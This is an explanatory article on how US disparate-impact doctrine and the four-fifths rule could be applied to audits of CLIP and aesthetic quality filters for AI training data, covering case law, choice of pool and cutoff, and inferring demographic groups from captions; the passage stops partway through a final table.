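# Applying the four-fifths rule and disparate impact tests to quality filters for AI training data

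## What the employment test measures and what a data filter does

In US law, a neutral rule or procedure has a disparate impact when it disadvantages one protected group more than another, whatever the intent behind it. The idea developed in employment cases, where the procedure is usually a hiring or promotion test and the first check is to compare the share of each group's applicants who passed. The best-known version is the four-fifths rule. When one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, US enforcement agencies have generally regarded this as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for the statistical disparity.

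Training data filters can leave a similar gap. Image generators and language models learn from material scraped from the web. Before training, developers usually run that material through a quality filter, a model that scores each item and keeps those above a threshold. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited a widely used image filter and found that it excluded data relating to LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audited a different filter, which scores how attractive an image is. That filter disproportionately kept images whose captions mentioned women and tended to drop images whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. Nobody designed either filter to do this, so the employment doctrine looks like a natural fit.

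### Disparate impact in employment law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal statute on job discrimination. It covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and it supports two kinds of claim. The U.S. Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* describes both. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, such as a manager throwing away applications from women. Disparate impact does not require intent. For example, requiring every applicant to lift 100 pounds can screen out far more women than men, even if the manager did not mean to exclude women.

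The second kind of claim goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. At its Dan River plant in North Carolina, Duke Power had confined Black employees to the Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma for the other departments. On July 2, 1965, the day the Civil Rights Act took effect, it added two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had a diploma, compared with 12% of Black men. The gap was wider on the tests. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, found that 58% of white people and 6% of Black people passed a battery that included the same two tests.

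The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, and the Supreme Court left that finding in place. It still ruled against Duke Power, because good intentions do not excuse requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" against minority workers without showing who can do the job. The company had never seriously studied whether the diploma or the tests were related to the work, and employees who had neither were doing the work well. If the company had been able to show that its requirements were related to the jobs, the same gap in pass rates might have been lawful.

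Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a case now runs in three steps:

1. The person bringing the claim shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact, usually with statistics. Lawyers call this the prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to make the other side answer.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity.
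3. If the employer manages that, the claimant can still win by pointing to an alternative practice that would meet the employer's needs with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

The first step of a disparate impact test compares groups' selection rates to show whether there is a disparity to explain. The argument about whether the practice was reasonable comes afterwards.

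Federal agencies had been issuing different guidance on employment tests until 1978, when four of them (the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Justice and the Department of Labor) adopted the *Uniform guidelines on employee selection procedures*. Under these Guidelines, an employer whose test had an adverse impact was expected to validate it by producing evidence that the test predicts or represents performance on the job. Validation was technical and expensive, and an employer whose test had no adverse impact could skip it, so the size of the gap that counted as adverse impact made a large financial difference. The agencies set the threshold at 80%, a figure that a panel of 32 professionals had developed for California's Fair Employment Practice Commission in 1971.

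A small example shows both how the rule works and why nobody should lean on it too hard. It comes from Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, an article by a computer scientist and a law professor. A firm gets applications from 100 men and 100 women and hires 30 of the men and 20 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%. Men have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for women is

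0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67

which is below 0.8, and the agencies would generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact. (With 24 women hired, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the firm would have cleared the line.) Now shrink the firm. Ten men and ten women apply, and it hires three men and two women. The ratio is still 0.67. But if the firm had happened to hire one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have shown an adverse impact against men. The ratio measures the size of a gap and carries no information about whether chance could have produced it, which is why courts generally prefer tests of statistical significance.

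The four-fifths rule has exceptions in both directions (EEOC, 2024). A gap small enough to pass the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct has discouraged applicants from one group. A gap large enough to fail the rule may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if special recruiting has made one group's applicants unusual. Raghavan and Kim point out that courts have found disparate impact where the ratio was above four-fifths, and have declined to find it where the ratio was below. The rule is a rule of thumb for deciding which employers deserve a closer look, and the Supreme Court has described it as no more than that. It may lose even this role, because the EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines that contain it, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

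Computer scientists have tended to adopt the four-fifths ratio without the rest of the legal test. Raghavan and Kim criticize developers of hiring algorithms for treating a passing ratio as proof of compliance with the law, which it is not. Anyone applying the ratio to training data could make the same mistake.

### How the filters work

Most large open image datasets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. Dataset builders extract each image link together with its alt-text, the short description that a website supplies for screen readers and for when the image fails to load. Below, "caption" means this alt-text, and much of it is bad. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home page images had no alt-text, and 10.9% of those that had some carried useless text such as "blank". Other sites write alt-text to rank higher in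 search results. A model that learns from image-caption pairs needs captions that describe the images, and nobody can check billions of them by hand.

The standard answer is a CLIP filter. CLIP is a model from OpenAI, trained on 400 million images with English text. It has one component that turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) and another that turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Training pulls the two lists together when the image and text belong together, and pushes them apart when they do not. To filter a dataset, the curator computes both embeddings for each pair and takes their cosine similarity:

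s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the image embedding, v is the caption embedding, and s is 1 if they point in the same direction. The curator keeps the pair only if s is above a threshold.

LAION, a non-profit that assembles open datasets, used a threshold of 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, the English part of a later and larger dataset. Cutoffs around this level discard most of the pairs they are applied to, even though they sound low. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) provides a public test bed for filters, built around a pool of 12.8 billion pairs. Its CLIP filter keeps the top 30% of the pool, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with another. A score of 0.26 would therefore fail under the first version and pass under the second, so interpreting a CLIP score requires knowing which version produced it.

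LAION's filter applies a fixed threshold to each pair's score, while DataComp's keeps the top-scoring 30%, so whether it keeps a pair also depends on the other pairs in the pool. Employers face the same choice between setting a pass mark and filling a fixed number of vacancies. Selection rates can be calculated in either case.

A CLIP filter uses CLIP to score how well a picture matches its text, so a dull photo with an accurate caption can outscore a superb photo whose caption is a file name. Anything CLIP learned badly also affects the score. OpenAI's documentation put every deployed use of CLIP out of scope, and Hong and colleagues point out that filtering the training data for a deployed model is a deployed use.

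An aesthetic predictor ignores the caption. The main example is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which uses a small network to turn an image's CLIP embedding into a score, roughly from one to ten, that predicts how much people would like the image. The network was trained on ratings that came mostly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. LAION released the results as nested subsets. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored 4.5 or more, and about 625,000 scored 6.5 or more, so the strictest cut keeps roughly one in 1,900 of the images in the loosest. Stability AI pre-trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on this dataset. Researchers also use the predictor to grade the output of image generators, so the same raters' preferences can affect both a model's training data and its evaluation scores.

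The two main kinds of text filter are crude blocklists and learned quality classifiers. C4, a popular web text dataset, used a blocklist to exclude any page that contained a listed word. For GPT-3, OpenAI collected text it considered good, including Wikipedia, and trained a classifier to tell that text from ordinary web pages. The classifier then scored new pages, so a page's "quality" meant its resemblance to the text OpenAI had chosen. Newer classifiers often keep this design but change the target. For FineWeb-Edu, an open dataset from 2024, the company Hugging Face had a language model rate pages for educational value and then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings.

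It is hard to establish which of these filters the large developers run in 2025 and 2026 because they now disclose less about their training data. Stability AI used to name the LAION datasets, but the documentation for its 2024 model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large lists only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data", without identifying the filter. Taylor and colleagues describe the LAION predictor as still widely used in 2026. Researchers fine-tune image models on the 6.5+ subset, and companies have used the predictor to curate internal datasets. This is decent evidence that aesthetic filtering remains common, but very little evidence about any particular company's threshold. Outside audits concentrate on LAION and DataComp largely because their data are open to inspection.

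### What corresponds to what

Applying the employment tests to a data filter is an analogy, because Title VII regulates how employers treat employees and applicants, not how filters treat images. The usually cited audits do not run the legal test either. Hong and colleagues compare the rates at which groups pass the filter. Taylor and colleagues report pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio between how often a word appears among the kept items and how often chance would predict. PMI compares a group with the average for the whole pool, while the four-fifths rule compares it with the group that has the highest pass rate, so the same filter can look quite different under the two measures.

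The arithmetic of the four-fifths rule also works for data filters, since a filter has a pool, a cutoff and a pass rate for each group. But job applicants want to be selected, while the people in scraped photographs never applied for anything, and some of them would prefer to be excluded. Taylor and colleagues themselves warn that greater inclusion in training data may make the harms of image generators worse. A low pass rate for a group could still cause harm later, for instance if the finished model handles that group badly, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

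Group membership is even less certain. The EEOC text calls for employers to keep records by sex and by listed races and ethnic groups. An image on the web has no such record, so an auditor has to guess, often from identity words in the caption. The categories also differ. For example, Hong and colleagues look at age, sexuality, language and region, but the Guidelines do not cover age discrimination.

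The nearest counterpart to job performance is the procedure that Gadre and colleagues use to compare filters. They train a CLIP model on the data each filter keeps, holding the training code and amount of computation fixed, and average the model's results over 38 test sets. Filtering clearly works by this standard. At the largest scale, their best filter raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, by 6.9 percentage points over no filtering. But the procedure evaluates the kept data only as a whole, much as an employer might judge a hiring test by the company's annual profits without checking how each hire performed.

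| In hiring | In data filtering | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | An image-caption pair or a document in the pool | Weak: an item is not a person, and the people it shows or mentions did not apply |
| Employer | The developer or curator who runs the filter | Partial: OpenAI built CLIP, LAION filtered with it, and Stability AI trained on the result |
| Selection | The filter keeps the item, so selection rate becomes pass rate | Good as arithmetic, weak as a benefit: a job is worth having, while a place in a training set may not be |
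| Protected class | Imputed group, often guessed from the caption | Weak: the guess can be wrong or missing, and the categories differ from those in the law |
| Job performance | The trained model's scores on downstream tests | Weak: the scores belong to the whole kept set, and no single item has one |

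## Choosing the pool, the filtering stage and the outcome to count

An employer normally has a list of who applied for a job and who got it. Someone auditing a data filter has to decide what counts as applying and being selected, and those decisions can move an impact ratio across the 0.8 threshold even if the filter stays the same. Auditors should make and record these decisions before they look at any results.

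### Which pool

Taylor and colleagues compared the 625,000 or so images in the LAION-Aesthetics 6.5+ set with the 4.5+ set of about 1.2 billion, which had itself been through several filters. LAION first removed very short captions and images of extreme sizes. A CLIP filter then reduced about 50 billion pairs to the 5.86 billion in LAION-5B, as Hong and colleagues report. Of these, 2.37 billion had English captions, and LAION's predictor cut them to the 4.5+ set, according to *LAION-Aesthetics* by LAION's founder, Schuhmann (2022).

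The same 625,000 images are 0.05% of the 4.5+ set, 0.03% of the 2.37 billion images before it, and about 0.001% of the 50 billion. The right pool depends on the question. For judging the aesthetic predictor, the natural pool is the 2.37 billion, because the predictor scored all of them. Starting from the 4.5+ set can hide part of the predictor's effect, because a group that lost a large share of its images at the 4.5 cut enters the comparison with only its better-scoring ones. For judging how groups fare between the web and the finished dataset, the auditor needs the earliest pool available. An English-only pool cannot reveal a gap between languages.

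A group can also be missing from the pool, so it has no pass rate and its absence won't show up in any ratio. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, found this when auditing Barcelona's public employment agency. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labor force, but none appeared at any stage of the hiring data. The cause could have been the agency's recruitment or the way somebody cleaned the dataset. Either way, an auditor would notice only by comparing the pool with an outside benchmark.

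Raghavan and Kim raise a related problem with software that searches a platform's candidate profiles and recommends ten people to a recruiter. Because nobody applied, the pool could be everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry, or everyone with suitable qualifications, and a firm can pick whichever gives the best ratio. It can also add strong candidates to the pool from the group with the lower selection rate. A curator could do the same with a data filter. Suppose 30% of items about group A pass and 20% of items about group B (200 of 1,000), for a ratio of 0.67. The curator then adds 200 stock photos of group B with careful captions, and 160 of them pass. Group B's pass rate rises to 30% (360 of 1,200) and the ratio to 1, even though the filter treats the original 1,000 items exactly as before.

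### Single stages and the whole pipeline

When each stage works on what the previous stage kept, and the comparison group stays the same, the impact ratios multiply. Three stages with ratios of 0.9 would each clear the four-fifths line comfortably, but together they give

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

which fails. This matters for reading the published audits, since most look at one stage. Hong and colleagues audited only the CLIP step in DataComp, which comes after a filter for toxic and sexual content. They point to earlier research in which hate speech detectors were more likely to label text by African Americans as offensive. If the toxicity filter had a similar fault, some groups would have lost ground before the audit began.

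A later stage can also offset a disparity from an earlier one, as happened in the US Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982, reproduced by FindLaw). A state agency required employees who wanted permanent posts as supervisors to pass a written exam, and Black candidates passed at a much lower rate than white candidates. About a month before trial, the state promoted people from the list of those who had passed, using what the appeals court described as an affirmative action program. Black candidates had the higher promotion rate overall. The exam counts below come from the transcript of the Supreme Court oral argument, and the middle row is calculated from them by division.

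| Step | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio, Black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written exam | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promotion, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Whole process | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects each individual's chance to compete, so promoting other people of the same race does not make up for shutting someone out with an unjustified exam. Because the exam was a pass-fail barrier, the state had to justify it.

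Justice Powell's dissent is somewhat persuasive. He argued that because the plaintiffs had proved their case with group figures, the employer should be free to answer with them too. The enforcement agencies took a middle position in the Uniform Guidelines. They would not usually act against one component of a process whose overall result showed no adverse impact, but they left open whether the component was lawful.

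The majority's reasoning does not fully apply to training data, because an image has no right to compete. If the only concern is what a model learns, the final mix matters most, and the dissent's approach seems to fit better. Testing single stages is still useful in practice. A developer cannot tell from a pipeline total of 0.73 which filter to fix. Developers also reuse filters, such as the LAION predictor, in new pipelines that may lack whatever offset the effect in the first one.

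In a recent hiring example from Galdón-Clavell, a gap appeared only when the results were split by type of job as well as by stage. Women were 51.5% of the people registered with the Barcelona agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for mid-salary jobs the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.786, and for full-time jobs the ratio was 0.758. Women did slightly better than men for low-salary and part-time jobs. A similar check on a data filter would calculate separate ratios for, say, news photos, product shots and portraits.

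Auditors often cannot see every stage. The Barcelona agency used a commercial search platform that returned matching profiles and kept no record of the ones it left out, so nobody could calculate a pass rate for that step. Auditors of training data face the same problem whenever a curator publishes only the items that passed the filters. They can then only report a ratio for the visible stages and name the missing ones.

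### Where the cutoff falls

Even if a filter's scores stay the same, moving the cutoff changes the impact ratio, sometimes by a lot.

Take two groups of images whose scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, and let group A's average be higher by 0.1 standard deviations. This is a very small difference. A random image from group A would outscore a random image from group B only about 53% of the time. If the cutoff sits t standard deviations above group A's average, then

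impact ratio for B = (1 − Φ(t + 0.1)) / (1 − Φ(t))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. If the cutoff lets through 30% of group A, t is 0.524 and 26.6% of group B passes. The ratio is 0.89, a clear pass. If the cutoff lets through 0.05% of group A, t is 3.29, only 0.035% of group B passes, and the ratio is 0.70. A bell curve drops away more and more steeply toward its edge, so the same small shift removes a bigger fraction of what is left. In this example the ratio falls below 0.8 once fewer than about 3.6% of group A's images pass.

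Schuhmann gives the size of LAION's English set at each published cutoff. The last column below illustrates the arithmetic by applying the same invented 0.1 gap, assuming group A passes at the rate shown. It does not measure any real group.

| Minimum score | Images kept | Share of the 2.37 billion | Ratio with a 0.1 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% | 0.92 |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% | 0.90 |
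| 5 | 600 million | 25% | 0.88 |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% | 0.75 |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% | 0.72 |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% | 0.69 |

The first version of Stable Diffusion trained on the 5+ set, while Taylor and colleagues focus on a cutoff of 6.5 because researchers commonly use it to mark high-quality images. A ratio measured at 6.5 is good evidence about the small sets people use for fine-tuning, but it could badly overstate the disparity in the data used to train that first model.

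Real scores need not follow bell curves of equal width, and if the widths differ, the direction of the disparity can change with the cutoff. Suppose group B's average is 0.1 higher than group A's, but its scores are less spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.9 against 1. At a cutoff equal to group A's average, 54% of B passes and 50% of A. At a cutoff 3 above group A's average, B passes at less than half of A's rate, so someone who checked only the first cutoff would miss the larger disparity against B.

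The harshest cutoff also may not do the most damage. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails the four-fifths rule over a difference of half a percentage point, while the second passes with a difference of 17 points. An audit should therefore report both the ratio and the difference in percentage points at every cutoff in use.

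A developer could also try different cutoffs until the ratio looks acceptable. That would leave the ranking unchanged, and people tend to reuse rankings. LAION's metadata includes each image's predicted score, so anyone who downloads the 4.5+ set can make a stricter cut.

### Counting what stays or what goes

If a filter keeps 0.05% of one group's items and 0.10% of another's, the impact ratio is 0.5. The same filter removes 99.95% of the first group's items and 99.90% of the second's, so an equally correct calculation using removal rates gives a ratio of 0.9995.

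Courts have faced this problem in cases about firings. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a hair test for drugs that the Boston police gave to officers and cadets every year. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black employees came back positive for cocaine, compared with 30 of 10,885 tests on white employees. Black employees failed at almost five times the white rate, but they passed 98.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for white employees. The ratio of pass rates was 0.99, so the police department could argue that it had satisfied the four-fifths rule.

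The First Circuit refused to let the four-fifths rule override a gap that was far too large to be chance. In its hypothetical, a department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers fires 90 Black officers and no white officers. The department passes the rule because 82% of Black officers keep their jobs, which is more than four-fifths of the 100% rate for white officers. Comparing firing rates instead would flag the gap, but a department that fired one Black officer and no white officers would then also fail, which the court thought was clearly wrong.

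For data filters, a sensible default is to count the rarer outcome. A strict aesthetic cut keeps very little, so the auditor should count what it keeps. A toxicity filter or blocklist usually removes a small share, so counting what stays would hide almost any disparity. If such a filter removes 2% of the text about one group and 10% about another, the ratio of pass rates is 0.90 / 0.98 = 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule even though the second group loses text at five times the rate.

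The odds ratio avoids the choice between counting kept items and counting removed ones. It divides kept items by removed items within each group and then compares the two groups. In the first example it is (0.05 / 99.95) / (0.10 / 99.90), or about 0.5, and counting removals instead gives the reciprocal, about 2. But the odds ratio has no four-fifths threshold, so an auditor who wants that benchmark still has to say which outcome it applies to. Rare outcomes also raise the court's one-officer problem again, which requires a significance test to handle.

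### Images, people, authors or websites

Image counts can be a poor substitute for counts of people, though they are the easiest to make because filters score images one at a time. Suppose a pool has 1,000 photos of one film star, of which 900 pass the filter, one photo each of 1,000 other women, of which 200 pass, and one photo each of 1,000 men, of which 400 pass. If we count images, 55% of the photos of women and 40% of the photos of men pass, so the impact ratio for men is 0.73 and men look disadvantaged. If we count people, 20% of the women (201 of 1,001) and 40% of the men appear in the kept set, so the impact ratio for women is 0.50.

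Counting people across a web dataset would mean recognizing the same face in different pictures, which is difficult and raises privacy problems. Hong and colleagues instead ran 100,000 images through Amazon's face analysis software, which found faces in about 18,000, and kept the 11,000 or so that showed exactly one face. This is a reasonable way to avoid deciding which of several people an image belongs to, but it leaves pictures of families, teams and crowds out of their face results.

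The author is arguably closer to a job applicant than the person in the picture is, because the filter grades the author's work. Taylor and colleagues ran the LAION predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and 177 scored 6.5 or more. Japanese art does very well when the count is by image rather than by author, but much of that success comes from two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, who made 55 of the 177.

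The 25 largest websites supply about 36% of the images in the 4.5+ set and about 52% in the 6.5+ set, so one site's habits can shift the result for a whole gender. For example, an online shop tends to write thousands of captions from one template, which may contain the word "women's". An easy check is to recalculate the ratio with each of the biggest sites left out in turn. If leaving out a single site changes the ratio a lot, the original ratio partly reflects that site and is weak evidence of how the filter treats the group.

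All of this also affects statistical tests, because the usual ones treat every item as independent evidence. In the Boston case, the police department objected that many of the same people had taken the test in several years. The First Circuit did not resolve the objection because the department had barely developed the argument. Scraped images can repeat far more often, and an auditor who treats 10,000 near-identical product photos as 10,000 independent trials will be much too confident in the result.

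The right unit to count depends on the question. Counting images suits questions about what a model learns, because the model trains on images. Counting people suits questions about whose likeness ends up in the dataset, and counting authors suits questions about whose work does.

### Is being kept a benefit?

The four-fifths rule treats the group with the lower selection rate as disadvantaged, an assumption that needs to be justified for training data.

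The argument in its favor is that a group whose data a filter cuts more heavily may get a worse model. Hong and colleagues infer this from earlier research suggesting that models need varied training data to be accurate for minority groups. They are especially concerned about what they call exclusion amplification, where a group that is already scarce in the pool also has a lower pass rate, so the filter makes it scarcer still. Taylor and colleagues similarly argue that image generators already do poorly with Native American and Persian art, and that a predictor that gives non-Western art low scores may make this worse. Both arguments are plausible, but neither team trained models with and without the filter to measure the effect.

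Inclusion can also harm people who never agreed to have their work used. The 6.5+ set draws disproportionately on sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work. Taylor and colleagues note that these communities have lost jobs to image generators, so a high score can mean that an artist's work is helping to build a competitor. The CLIP filter raises the same issue for teachers. Among the websites with the highest pass rates, Hong and colleagues found a marketplace where teachers sell lesson materials, along with many stock photo agencies. The owners of this material have more reason to seek payment than to welcome its selection.

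The harm to women may be more serious. The aesthetic predictor favors images whose captions mention women, and Taylor and colleagues expect this to increase the risk that models produce sexualized images of them. Apps for making fake nudes are already widespread. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot know whether the proprietary models involved used LAION's predictor or data, and they call for research on how aesthetic filtering affects sexual imagery. Even so, women's pass rate alone is a poor reason to conclude that the filter benefits them.

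Part of the disagreement arises because the benefit and the harm fall on different people. In hiring, the person selected gets the salary. When a filter keeps a photo of a woman, everyone who uses the model, including women who resemble her, shares any improvement, but only she loses control over the photo. A group can therefore gain from a high pass rate even when many of its members would rather have been left out.

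An auditor can deal with this by naming the harm first. A low pass rate is the warning sign if the concern is a model that works badly for some group, and a high pass rate is the warning sign if the concern is use without consent. For the second concern, treating exclusion as the favorable outcome and applying the four-fifths rule to exclusion rates does not work. Suppose a filter keeps 0.10% of the images of women and 0.05% of the images of men. The exclusion rates are 99.90% and 99.95%, so their ratio passes easily, even though the filter keeps women's images at twice the rate. The auditor can detect the disparity by comparing the two inclusion rates and counting the higher one as the worse result.

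## Assigning images and texts to demographic groups

To compare how often a filter keeps images of women and images of men, an auditor has to guess which images show women and which show men. A bad guessing method can create a disparity that the filter did not cause, or hide one that it did.

### What the employment test assumes

In a worked example from the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Uniform Guidelines, 80 white and 40 Black people apply for a job. The employer hires 48 of the white applicants and 12 of the Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.5. Every applicant in the example has exactly one recorded race.

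Real hiring data can come fairly close to identifying each applicant's group, because employers can ask. The agencies define an applicant as a person who has shown an interest in being considered. Asking is also the preferred method. J. J. Keller's compliance guide *How should a contractor obtain race/ethnicity information about its employees and applicants* (2025) tells contractors to rely on self-identification, to judge by appearance only after a person declines to answer, and never to let that judgment override what the person said. Fairfax County's personnel form *Ethnicity and Race Identification* makes the question voluntary but warns that the agency will try to judge from appearance if the answer is missing. Employers therefore use appearance to fill gaps, while an auditor of web images has to use it, or something worse, for everyone.

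The law also specifies the groups. Besides sex, the EEOC list has five racial and ethnic groups: Black, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, and white people who are not Hispanic. If an employer keeps no records on these groups and one of them is scarce in its workforce compared with the labor market, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data.

The agencies' exemption for small groups is poorly suited to training data. Employers don't have to test for disparate impact on a group that makes up less than 2% of both the local labor force and the applicants. This is reasonable in hiring, where 2% of the applicants might be three people. But LAION's aesthetic predictor scored 2.37 billion images, so a group that accounted for only 0.1% of them would still have more than two million images.

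Employers also don't have to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men, because the agencies thought a neutral test with no adverse impact by sex or by race was unlikely to have one on a combination of the two. Subgroups are still worth checking in data filters. The CLIP filter that Hong and colleagues audited removed older women and younger men at higher rates, and a comparison by sex alone can hide much of this difference.

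### Guessing from the caption

The easiest way to assign groups is to search captions for identity words. Most audits of this kind use the word list from *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), in which Dodge, Sap and colleagues studied the blocklist behind the C4 text dataset. The list consists of 22 search patterns covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Hong and colleagues later ran the same patterns over the captions of 12.8 million image-caption pairs, and Taylor and colleagues used a version of them on LAION-Aesthetics.

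The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a pattern for each identity term. The pattern wom[ae]n matches "woman" and "women", because the brackets mean "either of these letters". In latin[oax]s? the question mark makes the final "s" optional, so it matches "Latina", "Latinos" and "Latinx", among others. Each match should be a whole word, since m[ae]n would otherwise turn up inside "woman" and "element".
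2. Search every caption in the pool and add each match to that term's group. A caption that mentions "gay men" goes into two groups.
3. Read a sample of the matches and discard any pattern that mostly catches something else.
4. Calculate the pass rate for each remaining group.

The third step matters a lot and is easy to skip. When Hong and colleagues read captions containing "white" and "black", they found that the words mostly described clothing, so they dropped them from their analysis. This was the right decision, but it left them without the most common English words for the two racial groups that US discrimination cases most often compare.

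Taylor and colleagues kept "white" on their list. In the set of images scoring 6.5 or more, it appears in 9,617 captions, compared with 26 for "Latino" and its variants. Both terms have a PMI of −0.95, so both are rarer in the set than chance would predict. If captions in LAION resemble the ones that Hong's team read, the figure for "white" probably reflects objects such as shirts and walls more than white people.

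Other patterns have similar, predictable problems. "Christian" matches Christian Dior, "straight" matches straight-leg jeans, "man" matches the Isle of Man, and "male" and "female" match cable connectors. The patterns were made for web pages, where a mention of a group usually has a few hundred words of context. A caption may have only five words, and many captions come from online shops.

Even when a word refers to people, they may not be in the picture. A photo of a fishing rod could have the caption "Gift ideas for men who love fishing". Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on how often captions match the people pictured in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. For each of seven racial and ethnic groups, they found images with a related keyword in the caption and cropped out a million people. Three vision-language models, which answer questions about images,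 then labeled each crop. All three agreed with the caption's group in 33.5% of cases for Black people and 2.7% for Latino people.

These figures make captions look worse than they are for the narrower list of patterns. Girrbach's team also searched for country names, so a tourist photographed in Mexico would count as a mismatch. The team also told the models to answer only if they were sure. Still, 2.7% is very low, given that every image had a person in it.

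Captions also tend to mention race only when the writer thinks it needs mentioning. Taylor and colleagues call whiteness an "unmarked" category, meaning that a caption usually describes a white person as just "a person" or "a doctor". Classifiers that judge by appearance label about 28% of the people detected in LAION-400M as white, roughly four times as many as the next largest group. The captions that do say "Caucasian" are likely to be unusual. Stock photo agencies, for example, have reason to spell out what is in a picture, and the CLIP filter passes their images at very high rates. A high pass rate for "Caucasian" could therefore be due to stock photos, which would be a problem for the four-fifths rule if it made "Caucasian" the comparison group.

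A single image can show people from more than one demographic group, which makes it hard to assign to a group by its caption. In LAION-400M, 17% of the images of people show both men and women. In the sample that Hong's team checked for faces, nearly 40% of the images with a face showed more than one. An image captioned "Man proposes on beach" probably includes a woman, but the search would count it only under men. If a caption mentions both a man and a woman, the auditor has to decide whether to count the image twice or leave it out. The usual tests assume separate groups, so leaving such images out is safer for a direct comparison, although this removes most images of couples and families.

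Most captions don't mention a demographic group. The pattern that matched the most captions in the 6.5+ set, "woman" or "women", matched only 15,706 of about 625,000, or 2.5%. In LAION-400M, about 29% of the images show at least one person large enough to classify, and around 35% of those people look female. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough, but keyword search clearly misses most pictures of women.

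The search also misses people unevenly. A photo of a famous woman usually has her name in the caption, so the search skips it. The patterns are in English, but only 35.5% of the captions in Hong's sample were, so the search gives almost no information about people whose photos have captions in Hindi or Polish.

Finally, the patterns do not line up well with the groups that employers have to track.

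| Group in the Guidelines | Closest patterns on the list | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Women, men | woman, female, man, male | Usable, but they also match products such as "women's boots" |
| Black | black, African American | "Black" mostly describes clothing, and "African American" leaves out Black people elsewhere |
| American Indian | None | A search for "Indian" would mostly find India |
| Asian | Asian | Usable, but it also matches food and furniture |
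| Hispanic | Latino, Latina, Latinx | Misses "Hispanic", "Latin American" and nationalities such as "Mexican" |
| White, not Hispanic | white, Caucasian, European | "White" mostly describes clothing, and captions seldom mention whiteness |

Eight of the 22 patterns concern sexual orientation or gender identity and three concern religion, but the Guidelines' record-keeping list includes none of these categories. They are still worth auditing because a model can work badly for a group even if employers don't have to record it. However, a ratio for "lesbian" is based on matches to that word and has no counterpart in an employer's records.

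### When the caption is part of what the filter scores

Inferring demographic groups from captions has a more fundamental problem when the filter uses CLIP, because the caption supplies the group label and is also part of the image-caption pair that the filter scores.

Suppose a website has the same photo of a woman at a desk on two pages. One caption is "Woman working on a laptop in an office" and the other is "IMG_4032". A CLIP filter would probably keep the first image-caption pair and drop the second. A keyword search of the captions would put only the first pair in the group "woman", so the measured pass rate for women would be 100%, even though the filter dropped one of the two pictures of her.

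This could explain much of a striking number in Hong and colleagues' audit. Captions with "woman" or "women" pass the filter 61% of the time, compared with 30% for the pool as a whole. It looks as if the filter keeps women at twice the average rate. But a caption containing "woman" is nearly always in English, and OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. English captions pass 48% of the time. Since they make up 35.5% of the pool, the pass rate for everything else must be about

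(0.30 − 0.355 × 0.48) / 0.645 = 0.20

The advantage of captions containing "woman" shrinks from a factor of 2.0 to 1.3 when they are compared with other English captions. Part of the remaining advantage may arise because captions that say "woman" usually describe something visible, whereas many English captions are file names, slogans or strings of search terms.

When Hong's team grouped images by the face in the picture, the direction reversed. Images that Amazon's face analysis software classified as male passed about 3.8 percentage points more often than images that it classified as female. These results can both be correct. Here is one invented set of numbers that produces the same pattern:

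| | Images of women | Images of men |
|---|---|---|
| Caption names the gender | 120 of 200 pass (60%) | 100 of 200 pass (50%) |
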